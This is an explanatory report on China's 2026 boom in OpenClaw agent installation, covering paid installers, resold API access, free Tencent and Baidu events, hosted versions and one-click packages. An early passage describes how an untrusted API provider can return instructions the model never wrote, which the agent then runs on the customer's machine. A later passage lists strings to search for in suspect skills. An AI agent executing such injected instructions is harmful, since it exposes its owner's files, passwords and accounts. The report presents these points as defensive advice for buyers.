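Some sellers installed OpenClaw for free and made their money on API access. They put their own service address and API key into the customer's settings, bought tokens from an AI company and resold them at a higher price. Users told 36Kr that a single task could take tens of thousands of tokens, and sometimes more than 100,000. At 50,000 tokens a task, a customer who gave the agent 20 tasks a day would use a million tokens a day. If the seller charged 5 yuan more per million tokens than they paid, they would earn 5 yuan a day from that customer, or about 150 yuan a month. That is more than the usual price of a remote installation, and the income would continue for as long as the customer used the agent.

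This isn't dishonest if the customer knows the price, but it gives the seller a reason to prefer settings that use a lot of tokens, and it puts a stranger between the customer and the model. *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* (2026), a safety notice from Shanghai Jianqiao University, advises OpenClaw users against API services and forwarding services from unknown third parties. It explains that whoever provides the API access can see everything the agent sends to the model, including any passwords and private documents it has read. The provider can also send back instructions that the model never wrote. OpenClaw can't detect this, so it runs them on the customer's computer as part of the task.

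### Did someone earn 260,000 yuan in a few days?

The best-known figure about the trade comes from a social media user who claimed to have made 260,000 yuan in a few days by installing OpenClaw. City News Service put the figure in a headline as 36,000 dollars and credited the newspaper Metropolis Daily. Xinmin Weekly repeated it almost three weeks later, attributing it to an internet user. These reports all seem to go back to one person's post, so they don't corroborate each other.

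At 500 yuan each, it would take 520 visits to bring in 260,000 yuan. At two hours per visit, excluding travel, that is 1,040 hours, or 43 days of nonstop work. At A-Cong's rate of three clients in two days, it would have taken almost a year. Xika would have needed more than two weeks even if she had accepted 30 customers every day, which would have required 60 hours of work a day.

The claim is somewhat less absurd if the work was remote. The seller would need 867 sessions to take in 260,000 yuan at 300 yuan each, the higher of the two reported remote prices, or 2,600 sessions at 100 yuan. One person could not do that many in a few days, but a team could. If Feng's 7,000 orders had come in over five weeks, his business would have averaged 200 a day and taken in 260,000 yuan in a little over five days. The figure is therefore possible as the sales of a large team, or of someone who also sold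 courses, computers or API access, but it is not believable as the earnings of one technician going door to door.

Posts like this one advertised the trade to new installers as well as to customers, and the man who visited Kha'Zix had entered the business after reading such posts. Anyone who expected to get rich from home visits was likely to be disappointed. Three visits a day at 500 yuan would bring in 1,500 yuan, good money in most Chinese cities, but only while the orders lasted. Tencent was already installing OpenClaw free for people who queued, and Xinmin Weekly reported that within about a week of the boom in home visits, sellers were advertising removal.

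### Anxiety, ignorance and time

Hao asked whether home installation met a real need or was an "anxiety tax". Sellers provided some of the best evidence for the tax. Several programmers told her that, apart from online publishers and cross-border traders with clear needs, many customers had seen OpenClaw online and wanted it installed before they had thought about what to use it for. A-Cong told 36Kr that "everyone is anxious" and that people who were not using OpenClaw felt they were already falling behind.

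Zhu Feng, an entrepreneur and product specialist whom Hao interviewed, thought ordinary people would do better to learn to use the AI models they already had than to spend 500 yuan on an installation. He said installing OpenClaw is only the start, because what it can do depends heavily on the model and the settings. He added that some Chinese platforms do not let automated software work properly on them, for security, copyright or business reasons, which rules out many of the tasks buyers had seen in videos.

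Tencent Cloud says on its marketing page that people paid for installation only because they did not realise how easy it had become to run OpenClaw on a rented server, which takes 30 minutes and no code. Tencent rents out those servers, so it had a commercial interest in saying this. Running OpenClaw on a server would also not have suited customers who wanted help with files on their own computers. But many customers had no particular task in mind, and Tencent was probably right about them.

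Anxious people could buy more than home visits. Da Tan, a former cryptocurrency entrepreneur who went to several OpenClaw events in Shenzhen, sorted the people on stage into three groups: sellers of special OpenClaw computers that would supposedly pay for themselves within six months, sellers of 99-yuan training camps, and founders promoting their own companies. A technician who charges 500 yuan and leaves behind a working agent looks fairly honest compared with the computer sellers. Da Tan estimated that at least 30 percent of the people at two of these events were familiar faces from the crypto world.

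Sellers could also argue that they saved people time, and the evidence supports this. Xu Feng, who has ten years of experience in software design, needed nearly two days to set up his advanced version of OpenClaw. Jean, a former cryptocurrency founder, needed one day. Many users told 36Kr that installation took half an hour and debugging took one or two days. For someone who earns 20,000 yuan a month, 500 yuan is a little more than half a day's pay, so hiring a technician to avoid losing a weekend could be sensible. The argument weakened as easier installation methods appeared. Liu Xi, who works in family education, installed OpenClaw about a month after Xu and needed only a few minutes with these methods.

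The claim that sellers taught beginners is harder to judge. A-Cong's clients from e-commerce and online media never asked him about security, and some wanted the agent on their everyday computers. A conscientious installer could have warned them about the risk, but they would not have learned of it from a video or a command. Kha'Zix's installer was less able to teach anyone. Xika defended people who bought without a purpose because she thought they might learn what the agent could do and remember it when a suitable task came up. A programmer who does home visits told 36Kr that a client in foreign trade uses OpenClaw to search social media and LinkedIn for influential people and business opportunities.

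Some of the anxiety that sellers profited from had other sources. A-Li, who does administrative work at a state-owned company, got her copy from a programmer friend. Like the paying customers, she didn't know what to do with it, even after three days, because her work is mostly writing speeches and documents and her company already has an efficient way of doing that. Xika said that people in the internet industry, herself included, were the most anxious because they knew best which parts of their jobs AI could take over.

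Tianyu Fang, who writes about technology in China, points out that people there already commonly paid for one-off IT help. Lobster installers can be seen as successors to the technicians who came to reinstall Windows, and the repair businesses that became lobster brokers fit his description. This history makes the trade much less strange than the headlines suggested. But unlike a reinstalled copy of Windows, OpenClaw continues to run up token charges after the technician leaves, and it can send messages in its owner's name.

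On balance, the charge of exploitation is weak for a remote installation at 50 to 100 yuan, because the buyer got several hours' work done for the price of a meal out. The charge is stronger for a 2,000-yuan skill or a resold API key, where the seller knew the cost and the buyer could not find it out.

### What a buyer could check

Buyers had to trust the installer, who for an hour or two controlled a computer that might hold their documents, saved passwords and work accounts. In its notice, Shanghai Jianqiao University warns that an untrustworthy installer could plant malicious software or steal API keys, but it does not name a case in which this happened. Sun Linjun, chief executive of the software company Intelligence Indeed, told 36Kr that buyers should be present and watch everything the installer does, especially during remote control. According to KrASIA, the safest helper was a programmer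 friend whom the buyer already trusted.

Watching helps only if the customer knows what to look for. Four things were within a beginner's reach.

**Where the software came from.** The normal installation command downloads a script from OpenClaw's own website, openclaw.ai. *OpenClaw Docker*, a page of Chinese installation notes, gives the Mac and Windows versions of the command, which a customer could compare with what the technician typed. A different command could simply mean that the technician was using a Chinese mirror. A file that the technician brought on a USB stick or sent through a chat was more worrying, because the customer could not see where it came from.

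The customer could check whose API key the agent was using by logging in to the AI company's developer site, sending the agent a message and seeing whether the recorded use went up, sometimes after a short delay. If it did not, the agent was probably running on someone else's account. If the technician had seen the customer's key, the customer could delete it, create a new one and paste that into OpenClaw, which takes a few minutes and makes any copy of the old key useless. A spending limit, where the company offers one, caps the charges from a stolen key or an overactive agent. The customer also needed to own the Feishu app, because its ID and secret give access to the bot.

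The customer could ask for a list of the skills the technician had added, open the text file in each skill's folder and try each skill on a real task. One developer, speaking to 36Kr, recommended searching the files for "curl", "wget", "base64" and "bash -c". The first two download things from the internet, the third can disguise text, and the last runs a command. Legitimate skills use them too, so finding one was a reason to ask what it was for. If the technician could not explain a skill, the customer could delete it.

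After a remote installation, the technician could still reconnect if the remote-access program started with the computer and accepted a fixed password, even if the customer had closed its window. The simplest solution was to uninstall that program. The customer could then type `openclaw devices list`, which shows the phones and computers allowed to connect to the Gateway, and remove any that belonged to the technician. If the technician had sent the agent a test message from their own Feishu account, that account might still have permission to give the agent orders, and the customer had to remove it separately.

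These checks catch carelessness and simple dishonesty, but they would not catch a skilled thief, who could use two hours and an administrator's password to hide a program unrelated to OpenClaw. Only erasing the computer and reinstalling its operating system would reliably remove it, and that is much easier on a spare machine than on one that holds personal files.

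## Free installation events and copies hosted in the cloud

In March 2026, Tencent and Baidu staff also installed OpenClaw for free at company events. Tencent's staff mostly set it up on the company's cloud servers, and Baidu's probably did the same. This kept the agent away from visitors' personal files, but it also made the visitors customers of the company's cloud business.

### Tencent's event in Shenzhen

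The event on Friday, 6 March began as a session for employees. Zhong Yucheng, who runs Tencent's business in small cloud servers, described its origins in an interview in Cheng Zi's *Tencent gets bolder with agentic AI as OpenClaw sparks hype and competition*. On 1 March Tencent Cloud offered several hundred free OpenClaw trial vouchers to its staff, who claimed them all in under 20 seconds. Many then asked how to install OpenClaw, so Zhong's team planned a session on the plaza outside the headquarters. Colleagues suggested inviting the public, and a video announcing the event went viral.

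Zhong's team first recruited ten volunteers and trained them for an hour or two, then doubled their number after the video spread. On the day, the queue began forming at 9 a.m., and the team called in nearly ten more people. Zhong said about 80 percent of the visitors had no technical background. Visitors included a retired engineer in his 60s, a mother with a pushchair and some primary school pupils.

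Nearly 1,000 people brought their laptops to Tencent's free installation event, according to Cheng Yu (2026) in *'AI lobster' propels launch of localized Chinese products*, while Caixin's *Tencent Moves to Bring OpenClaw AI Assistant Into WeChat* (2026) puts the number above 1,000. Tencent counted more than 500 completed installations, so perhaps half the people left without one. The team had allowed five minutes per person, but explaining and debugging took 20 to 30. At that pace, 500 installations would have kept 30 volunteers busy for roughly six to eight hours each, so Tencent's count is believable but would have left little time for breaks.

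Alex Li, who runs a small ski brand, queued for about three hours. The installation took a few minutes, and he spent much longer asking questions. He thought people had come largely for the chance to talk to Tencent's engineers.

Reporters disagreed about where OpenClaw was installed. Sun (2026), in *China's OpenClaw Craze Amid Tencent's Launch of Related Products*, wrote that visitors had it installed on their own computers, and Gordon also mentioned laptops. But CNBC's *Lobster buffet* (2026) reported that Tencent helped "hundreds" of people install it on Tencent Cloud.

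CNBC is probably right about most of the visitors. Zhong said his team held the session because setting up OpenClaw in the cloud is more complicated than installing it locally and needs some explanation. For a later event, Tencent Cloud (2026) told participants to bring a laptop and log in to their Tencent Cloud accounts to get the free installation. The laptop was for setting up a remote server. A reporter who saw rows of open laptops could easily have assumed that OpenClaw was being installed on them.

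Visitors could have made the same mistake. Someone who thought the agent was on their laptop would have wondered why it could not find their files, and might not have realised they had a server to cancel.

Tencent later set up installation points in 17 Chinese cities, according to All About Industries' *Local AI Agents in China*. The same article says a Chinese technology site mocked the middle-aged women in the queue for not knowing what Node.js was. They did not need to know this to use a server with OpenClaw already installed. Zhong responded to such jokes by saying that people who had tried an agent were already ahead of most others.

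### Baidu's event in Beijing

On 11 March, hundreds of people queued at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing, where engineers helped them set up their agents. Zheng Huimin, a 24-year-old student waiting with friends, wanted to find out "what tasks it can actually help me accomplish" (AFP, *AI agent 'lobster fever' grips China despite risks*, The Star, 2026). Neither AFP nor CNBC reported how many installations were finished.

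Baidu's engineers seem more likely to have installed OpenClaw on cloud servers than on people's laptops, although the evidence is thinner than for Tencent. Captions on AFP's photographs describe people queuing to have it installed on their laptops, but the press described Tencent's event in the same way. *Zhipu, ByteDance, Other Chinese Internet Giants Launch OpenClaw Versions* reports that Baidu's cloud unit had just released a four-step visual procedure for deploying OpenClaw. Gao Rui, a product manager in that unit, told AFP that company subsidies had cut the cost of running OpenClaw in the cloud to about the price of a cup of coffee.

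The same day, TechNode's *Baidu launches zero deployment OpenClaw service DuClaw* (2026) reported that Baidu had released a version that runs in a browser and needs no installation. Visitors who only wanted to try the agent might have been able to use this version instead of queuing.

### Renting a server with OpenClaw already on it

Tencent Cloud Lighthouse rents out small servers that customers control over the internet. Tencent Cloud's customer guide, *Mastering OpenClaw*, explains how to order one with OpenClaw installed.

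The customer picks the OpenClaw template, a region and a server size, then pays. The guide recommends two processor cores and 4 GB of memory. A server in mainland China suits people who use a Chinese model or QQ, Tencent's older chat app, while an overseas server suits Discord users. After payment, Tencent creates the server with OpenClaw and the other software it needs.

Cloud hosting removes most of the technical work of a local installation. The customer does not have to install Node.js, correct a PATH setting or wait for a download from GitHub, and avoids the problems with Windows because the server runs Linux. With templates from 29 January or later, the Gateway also runs in the background automatically.

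The customer still needs an account, an API key and some credit to use a model. They create the key on the AI company's site and paste it into a form on Tencent's site, which then displays "Model added successfully". The guide does not mention checking the account's balance, so a Lighthouse customer could end up with an agent that does not reply, as Ami did.

Customers also have to connect chat apps themselves. Tencent provides forms for QQ, Feishu, DingTalk and WeCom (the office version of WeChat), so customers can enter an app's ID and secret without using a terminal. But Feishu users still have to create the enterprise app that the ID and secret belong to. Connecting WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord required typing commands.

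Claims about setup time range from seconds, in Tencent Cloud's *Deploy the OpenClaw Assistant on the cloud in seconds*, to 30 minutes, on the marketing page that Tencent aimed at people who were paying for home visits. Sun gives five minutes. A server may well start in seconds, but a beginner also has to get a key and connect a chat app. The 20 to 30 minutes at the Shenzhen event are the best guide for beginners, though visitors there had a trained helper beside them.

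The customer also has to look after the server once the helper has gone. If the forms for the model and chat apps are missing because the template is too old, the guide recommends reinstalling the server with the current template. A retiree who went home from the plaza with a working agent had little reason to know this, or to know that reinstalling without first making a backup would lose everything on the server, including the agent's memory.

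According to Jiemian's *Tencent unveils five OpenClaw agents in race to control AI interfaces*, Tencent aims its cloud version of OpenClaw, on Lighthouse, at developers and businesses that need agents running around the clock. Its simpler desktop products, WorkBuddy and QClaw, were still largely internal on 6 March, the day of the event. Tencent's volunteers therefore set up the cloud version for a crowd in which four out of five people had no technical background.

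### Letting the company run everything

Users of a fully managed version open a web page or an app, log in and start typing. The company installs OpenClaw on a server, keeps it running and supplies the model. The main Chinese versions differed in what they included.

Moonshot was among the first model developers to offer a managed version of OpenClaw, called Kimi Claw. TechNode's *OpenClaw sparks boom as Chinese firms race into the AI agent era* (2026) describes a one-click, no-code setup and free computing power for the agent's calls to the model.

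**MaxClaw.** MiniMax, another model developer, launched its version on 25 February, according to the product directory Clawverse. It runs on MiniMax's own model and connects to several chat apps. It comes with more than 10,000 "Experts", agents already set up for particular jobs. Beginners therefore have less need to find and configure skills, though they still have to choose among the Experts.

**ArkClaw.** ByteDance's cloud unit, Volcano Engine, launched ArkClaw on 9 March. Users open it from a web page, which removes the technical barrier, and it works closely with Feishu. CnTechPost's *ByteDance joins OpenClaw race with launch of cloud-based ArkClaw* (2026) reports that subscribers to Coding Plan, Volcano Engine's package of AI models for programmers, got access first. Office workers who wanted ArkClaw in its first days therefore had to buy a subscription meant for programmers.

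**DuClaw**, Baidu's version, needs no API key and lets users switch between DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax models. It can use Baidu's search engine, online encyclopaedia and academic search from the start, so users do not have to set up web search. At launch it worked only on the web, so users did not have to connect Feishu, but they also could not give the agent orders through a chat app. Baidu planned to add chat apps later.

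Alibaba Cloud took a similar approach on phones with an app called JVS Claw, which Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) describes as usable by people with no coding skills.

The table compares the work left to the user.

| Step | Own computer | Rented server (Lighthouse) | Fully managed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing OpenClaw and Node.js | User does it | Tencent does it | Company does it |
| Keeping the Gateway running | User sets up a background service and leaves the computer on | Automatic with recent templates | Automatic |
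| Getting a model | User opens an account, buys credit and enters a key | User opens an account, buys credit and enters a key | Company supplies one or more models |
| Connecting a chat app | User does it, partly in the terminal | User fills in a form for Chinese apps and types commands for some foreign ones | Depends on the product |
| Paying for the computer | User already owns it | User pays rent | Usually part of a subscription |

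Managed versions removed the steps that Ami and Xiaojun's customer could not complete, because the company supplied the model along with the agent. A user could still run out of credit or use up a monthly allowance, but had only one company to pay and therefore one account to check.

### Choosing between a hosted and a local copy

The best argument for a hosted version is that it limits what the agent can damage. An agent on a laptop can delete the owner's documents if it misreads an instruction, while an agent on a server can reach only what is on the server and in the accounts the owner has connected. Tencent's guide says that OpenClaw's community advised against installing the agent on a main personal computer. Tencent sells the hosted alternative, but the advice is sound, especially for a beginner who cannot judge which permissions to grant.

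Separation offers only limited protection, because an agent needs access to some of the owner's data to be useful. Frank Gao, an engineer who runs his social media accounts through OpenClaw, told AFP that an agent with someone's digital keys can in theory reach every service they have authorised. If it has the password, an agent in a data centre can delete email just as one on a laptop can. Engineers at Volcano Engine told Caixin that moving OpenClaw to the cloud does not by itself remove the risk. The provider has to keep its servers isolated, limit what the agent's code can do and keep records of its actions.

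Hosted versions have a clearer advantage for tasks that must run on schedule, such as a morning news summary, because they keep running when the owner's computer is off. Some early users got the same result by buying a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and leaving it on all day. An old computer would work just as well and cost nothing, if someone could install OpenClaw on it.

Against this, the user has to keep paying for a hosted version, whether or not the agent does anything useful that month.

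Users also depend on the provider, much more with a managed version than with a rented server. Lighthouse customers can connect models from outside Tencent's list, including GPT and Gemini, and can log in to the server and download their files. According to Samer, in *ByteDance Launches ArkClaw*, ArkClaw offers only Chinese models, and Volcano Engine deletes a user's data within 24 hours if the subscription lapses. Samer was writing for a competing host and had a reason to stress both points. But if Samer described the deletion rule correctly, it is a serious drawback, because an agent becomes more useful as it learns its owner's habits. Providers can also change their terms. Volcano Engine at first included ArkClaw free with the Pro version of Coding Plan, then ended the offer, according to the title of its notice, *Coding Plan Pro 套餐赠送 ArkClaw 活动下线公告*.

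MiniMax also stores MaxClaw users' data on its own platform. A product comparison on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC rates MaxClaw well for office work but advises against uploading core confidential information. Accountants and lawyers who follow that advice can't use MaxClaw for many of the documents they would most like help with.

A hosted agent also cannot use the programs on its owner's computer, so it needs an official connection to each service instead. Fu Sheng's local agent, for example, opened WeChat on his machine, which a hosted agent could not have done. Tencent's sales page presents local installation as the riskier choice, but it still describes the local agent as a tool that "personalizes with your files".

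A fully managed version would probably have been better for most of the people in the Shenzhen queue. They had no technical training and mostly wanted to see what an agent could do, which requires neither a Linux server nor access to personal files. People who already knew they wanted help with their own files needed a local copy. A rented server made most sense for those who wanted to choose their own model and did not mind maintaining a machine.

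### Why the companies gave installation away

On 9 March, Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Offer Free OpenClaw Installations to Boost Cloud Services* (2026) reported that Tencent, ByteDance and others were offering free installation and tutorials to attract more cloud customers. OpenClaw's difficult setup helped them do this, because few beginners would have had a reason to rent a server if they could have installed the software on any laptop with one click.

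Like the small sellers who installed OpenClaw for free and resold API access, a cloud company makes its money after the installation. It can charge rent for as long as the customer keeps the server, and may also sell the tokens, so it can afford to give away half an hour of an employee's time. Tencent published its prices.

Tencent's guide lists seven choices of model, but its worked example uses the DeepSeek model hosted by Tencent Cloud and links directly to the page for creating a key. A beginner who follows the example exactly will pay Tencent for the model's tokens as well as the server.

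Companies that earned nothing from users after installation had less reason to work for free. On 10 March the online retailer JD.com opened a page where customers could pay 399 yuan for remote help from Lenovo's computer maintenance team, CNBC reported. Customers were paying for labour and a well-known brand, at a price at least four times what freelancers on Xianyu typically charged for a remote installation.

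Zhong denied that Tencent had planned the event as marketing for its other products, saying "we didn't think that far ahead". Jiemian describes it as part of a push for recurring revenue from AI models and computing power. Zhong's account of how the event began is convincing, since a company planning a major campaign would have trained more than ten volunteers. But his team's business was renting out servers, and it chose to help people with the version that runs on them. Zhong also said that Tencent's product teams quickly coordinated their plans once the crowd appeared.

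By about 10 March, more than 100,000 customers had deployed OpenClaw on Lighthouse, according to Tencent figures reported by Caixin and Jiemian. This total counts deployments, so it includes customers who paid a promotional price, tried the agent once and never came back. The roughly 500 people Tencent helped on the plaza would make up 0.5% of it. If Tencent recovered the cost of the event, it did so through photographs of the queue, which reached far more people than the volunteers could.

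Tencent's shares rose 7.3 percent on 10 March, their biggest one-day gain in a year. The company had also just presented its desktop products and a way to control OpenClaw from WeChat, which may also have contributed to the gain.

Moonshot and MiniMax had a slightly different motive, because they mainly sell access to their models and each new OpenClaw user might become a heavy user of them. TechNode reported that Moonshot attracted many users by offering free computing power for Kimi Claw, and a source at the company told Caixin that subscriptions had risen sharply.

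ByteDance could also gain through Feishu. Caixin reported that Feishu broadcast daily OpenClaw tutorials from 6 March and also raised the number of free requests an agent could make to the app. A small business that ran its agent through Feishu would have to reconnect everything if it moved to DingTalk or WeCom.

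## One-click packages for Windows and Mac

Hosted versions saved beginners from installing OpenClaw but could not access the files on their laptops. In the same weeks, Chinese companies released one-click packages for people who wanted an agent on their own computer. These Windows or Mac installers include the agent and the software it needs, so the user types no commands. Zhipu's AutoClaw and Tencent's QClaw contain OpenClaw itself, while Tencent's WorkBuddy and Alibaba's QoderWork are separate agents that do much the same job. Baidu's DuMate followed on 22 March. By April, at least 14 leading Chinese internet, AI and hardware companies had launched a hosted or local OpenClaw product, according to *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了* by the technology site ifanr (2026).

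### What the installer does instead of the user

Installing OpenClaw through the terminal required the user to combine Node.js, Git, OpenClaw from the npm catalogue, and a model from an AI company. Most errors occurred because a part was missing or another part could not locate it. With a one-click package, the user downloads and opens one file, and the installer copies the agent and its runtime (the software that runs it, which for OpenClaw is Node.js) onto the computer. The app uses its own copies, so an old version of Node.js elsewhere on the disk does no harm and the PATH setting no longer matters.

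The model is harder to package because it runs on a company's servers and each use costs money. Package makers solve this by having the user register with a phone number or a WeChat account. The app sends requests to the model under that account, and the maker deducts the cost from the user's credits. The user eventually has to pay, but never sees an API key. This would have helped Ami more than not having to use a terminal, since Ami had installed OpenClaw correctly but had no credit.

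A QR code does the same for chat apps. The user scans it with their phone to identify their account, and the software creates the bot or links the account.

Alibaba Cloud's instructions for the ordinary OpenClaw wizard show how many decisions a package has to make for its user. The wizard asks nine questions, starting with whether the user accepts that the software is powerful and inherently risky. Alibaba Cloud recommends putting off the four about the model, the chat app, the skills and the first conversation. A user who follows this advice finishes with an agent that cannot answer, and then has to add a key and a service address to the settings. The company's Mac guide, *Mac安装OpenClaw龙虾AI助手并接入飞书全流程*, begins by having the user check the Node.js version in a terminal.

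A package maker answers nearly all of these questions in advance, and it favours its own products. Zhipu's AutoClaw starts with a Zhipu model, and Tencent first designed QClaw for its own two chat apps, WeChat and QQ.

The table gives the main facts about four of the packages when they became available.

| | AutoClaw | QClaw | WorkBuddy | QoderWork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Zhipu | Tencent | Tencent | Alibaba |
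| Release in 2026 | 10 March | 20 March, after about 11 days of testing by invitation | 9 March | 12 February for Mac, 2 March for Windows |
| Agent inside | OpenClaw | OpenClaw | Tencent's own | Alibaba's own |
| Models | Zhipu's, or others through an API key | Chinese models supplied, others through an API key | Hunyuan, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax | Two levels, Standard and Flagship |
| Chat apps | Feishu | WeChat, WeCom, QQ, Feishu and DingTalk | WeCom, QQ, Feishu and DingTalk | None until 26 March |

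### AutoClaw

Zhipu released AutoClaw for Windows and Mac at the same time, with more than 50 skills and a free allowance, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches AutoClaw for one-click local AI deployment to rival tech giants*. Anyone could install it, but Pony-Alpha-2, a model Zhipu had tuned for OpenClaw, was at first open only to selected users. The model later became the default.

Datawhale's *One-Click Installation with AutoClaw*, a tutorial from a Chinese learning community, has four steps: downloading the installer, opening it, registering with a Chinese phone number and confirming a safety notice, and starting a chat. New users received 2,000 free credits for a limited time and could buy more in the app when those ran out.

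Before the first conversation, the user fills in a card with their name and occupation, a name for the agent and the kinds of work it will do. Datawhale allows 30 seconds for this. The card also has a switch that confines the agent to a working folder, which Datawhale recommends turning on.

That is good advice, but the default working folder is awkward to use because it sits inside a folder that Macs hide, one whose name begins with a full stop. A user who wants the PDFs on the desktop sorted has to choose another working folder, upload the files in the chat or turn the protection off. One of AutoClaw's ready-made requests is to collect popular posts about lobsters and save them in a spreadsheet on the desktop. With the switch on and the default folder unchanged, the agent would presumably not have permission to save it there.

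Datawhale counts 95 installed skills in AutoClaw, of which about 52 work immediately. The others first need something the user may not have, such as a program or login. The customer KrASIA described who paid 800 yuan for "common skills" had the same problem, though AutoClaw's users had not paid anyone to solve it.

The biggest saving was in connecting Feishu, which took eight steps by hand. BestHub's *Install OpenClaw in 1 Minute and Deploy It to Feishu* describes a single button that opens Feishu's developer site, creates the app, grants the permissions and sets up the connection. The bot appeared in Feishu after about two and a half minutes. *Install AutoClaw in One Minute*, by the blogger Old Zhang's AI Learning, reports the same result from a separate trial. The blogger found AutoClaw much more convenient than ordinary OpenClaw, which could take half a day to install. The blogger was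 used to testing AI software, so a beginner would probably have needed even longer to install OpenClaw by hand.

For work accounts, Datawhale also mentions a configuration guide for Feishu administrators, so employees whose company controlled its Feishu account might still have had to ask for help.

AutoClaw leaves parts of OpenClaw visible. Its settings include the Gateway's address and port (the numbered channel that other programs use to reach it), with a button to reconnect. If another program is using the port, AutoClaw tries the next ones. It can also import settings, conversations and skills from an existing copy of OpenClaw, which helped people who had already paid a technician to install it and wanted to switch without losing the agent's memory.

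Users could replace Zhipu's model with DeepSeek, Kimi or another, but they then needed a service address and an API key. This brought back the setup step that the package had removed for beginners. Old Zhang's AI Learning used this method to connect free models from Ollama, a service for running AI models.

### QClaw

QClaw began with Shuyu Zhang, a newly hired product manager at Tencent who became obsessed with OpenClaw soon after it took off in January, according to The Information. Zhang's idea was an OpenClaw agent that people could install with one click and control from WeChat. QClaw was one of eight OpenClaw-based products and services that Tencent introduced in March.

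News of QClaw first appeared on 8 March. CnTechPost's *Tencent tests QClaw to ride global OpenClaw wave* described it as a "wrapper", meaning that Tencent had simplified OpenClaw's installation and added Chinese models without rewriting the software. Tencent Cloud announced the internal test on 10 March. CnTechPost's *Tencent opens QClaw to public testing amid fierce AI rivalry* (2026) notes that users needed an invitation code until 20 March, so people who read about QClaw in the first week often could not use it. They could still pay 500 yuan for a home installation visit.

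Tencent Cloud's documentation page *QClaw* (2026) attributes the program to the Tencent PC Manager team and describes it as based on OpenClaw's open-source ecosystem. A separate *QClaw* page from CloudBase, Tencent's service for app developers, directs users to a settings file named after OpenClaw, `openclaw.json`, in a hidden folder called `.qclaw`. Folders like this can remain after a user deletes the app, so full removal may require deleting them separately.

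QClaw's main attraction was its support for WeChat, which almost everyone in China with a smartphone has. OpenClaw already supported Feishu, which was familiar to many office workers but few retirees. The public version of QClaw supported WeCom, Feishu and DingTalk in addition to WeChat and QQ. It also had a visual display of what the agent was doing and a page for switching recurring tasks on and off, both of which are easier for a beginner to understand than a log.

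#### What QClaw still asked of its users

QClaw (2026) published a setup guide for the international version on 5 April, with a title that gives the setup time as five minutes. The program needs at least Windows 10 or macOS 12, 4 GB of memory and 500 MB of disk space, which most laptops in use in 2026 would have had. On a Mac, the user drags the app into a folder and may have to click past a security warning. Users then create an account with an email address and password and connect a chat app. According to the guide, connecting takes 30 seconds for WeChat or QQ but two minutes for Telegram, where the user has to create a bot, copy a code and paste it into QClaw.

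On the next screen, the user chooses a risk level, decides whether the agent must ask for approval before taking dangerous actions, and grants it access to folders, other programs, the network and perhaps email. The guide's recommended settings let the agent read and change files in Documents and Downloads but only read those on the Desktop.

With these settings, the agent could list the PDFs on a desktop but not sort them into folders. The user would have to move the PDFs to Documents or change the permission. A careful beginner might never find out why this task, the most familiar example of what OpenClaw can do, had failed.

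QClaw's guide ends with a better test than the one on OpenClaw's beginners' page in February. The user sends a greeting, asks about the weather and has the agent organise the Downloads folder. The last request checks the model, connection and file permissions with a real task.

Its advice on faults is much less detailed. If installation fails, the user should restart the computer and try again. If the agent does not respond, the user should check that the app is running and restart it. OpenClaw's own troubleshooting pages were hard to read, but they helped users identify which part had stopped working. Fewer things can go wrong with a package, but when something does, the cause is harder to find.

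The trouble was most visible when users connected their own model, which in QClaw requires entering a service address, a technical format, an API key and the exact model name. CloudBase lists an error in which QClaw reports that all models are "temporarily rate-limited" and tells the user to try again in a few minutes. The actual cause is a wrong address, a wrong model name or a model that the user has not switched on. Waiting fixes none of these, so the user, like Ami, has a program that appears to work but gives misleading advice.

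Tencent Cloud also promises that all data stays on the user's device, but any text sent to a cloud model leaves the device, as it does with any local copy of OpenClaw.

By late April Tencent had opened a trial of QClaw outside China. eWeek's *Tencent Launches QClaw AI Agent Beta to Global Users on Windows, Mac* (2026) reports that the trial was limited to 20,000 users across five markets. Help Net Security's *Tencent’s QClaw AI agent app arrives on Windows and macOS* reports that downloading the app, registering and scanning a code takes about three minutes.

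### WorkBuddy

Tencent's other package, WorkBuddy, came from the team behind CodeBuddy, its AI tool for programmers. Chen reports in *Tencent launches WorkBuddy AI agent as OpenClaw craze spreads* that Tencent began testing it internally on 6 February, and that by the launch more than 2,000 employees had used it for tasks such as data analysis and office work. Tencent had planned to release it in mid-March. Ding Ning, who runs AI products for developers at Tencent Cloud, said in the interview with Cheng that the company moved the date forward because of public interest in OpenClaw. The main addition to the internal version was remote control from a chat app.

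WorkBuddy looked so much like OpenClaw that people disagreed about whether it was OpenClaw. Ding described it as a closed-source product with an architecture Tencent had already used in CodeBuddy and Cloud Studio. In the same interview, Zhong Yucheng called it "more of a local version of OpenClaw". A user called "Radish, Keep Going!" wrote in the guide *Install WorkBuddy and Connect It to WeChat in Just 10 Minutes* that OpenClaw is WorkBuddy's engine. Ding's account is the most reliable because Ding is responsible for the product and explained how it was built. Zhong was contrasting a program on a laptop with his own team's servers.

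TechNode's *Tencent launches OpenClaw-like workplace AI agent WorkBuddy* (2026) lists compatibility with OpenClaw skills among WorkBuddy's features, along with more than 20 of Tencent's own skill packages. Skills are mostly written instructions, so another agent can follow them if it has the tools they require. But because WorkBuddy is a different agent, an online answer that tells OpenClaw users to type `openclaw doctor` won't help WorkBuddy users when something breaks.

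Tencent Cloud's *What is Workbuddy?* describes how to install Workbuddy on Windows and Mac. The user runs the installer, logs in with a Tencent Cloud account or by scanning a code in WeChat, chooses which folders the agent may use, and turns on remote control. Tencent estimates that the installer takes one minute and the whole process takes three.

Folder permissions are an improvement on the standard OpenClaw installation. The agent starts without access to the whole disk, and the user adds folders as the work requires. Ding presented this limit as the most important protection against an agent being tricked into leaking secrets. It is also easy for beginners to understand because it requires no technical knowledge. Ding was less reassuring about third-party add-ons, comparing them to unverified phone apps.

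WorkBuddy offered users of the Chinese version 5,000 free credits from 9 to 31 March, but they had to find the usage page and claim them. Radish, Keep Going! describes the allowance as 5,000 tokens and warns that the agent stops responding once they run out. The figure almost certainly refers to credits, because 5,000 tokens would not have lasted through one ordinary task. The warning is more useful, because a package with no credit left fails much as Ami's copy did.

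The sources also differ on which models WorkBuddy offers. TechNode and Chen list five families that users can switch between, while Radish, Keep Going! found only the CodeBuddy model and no way to change it. That user may have had a different version. Few beginners would have minded, since they wanted to avoid decisions such as choosing a model.

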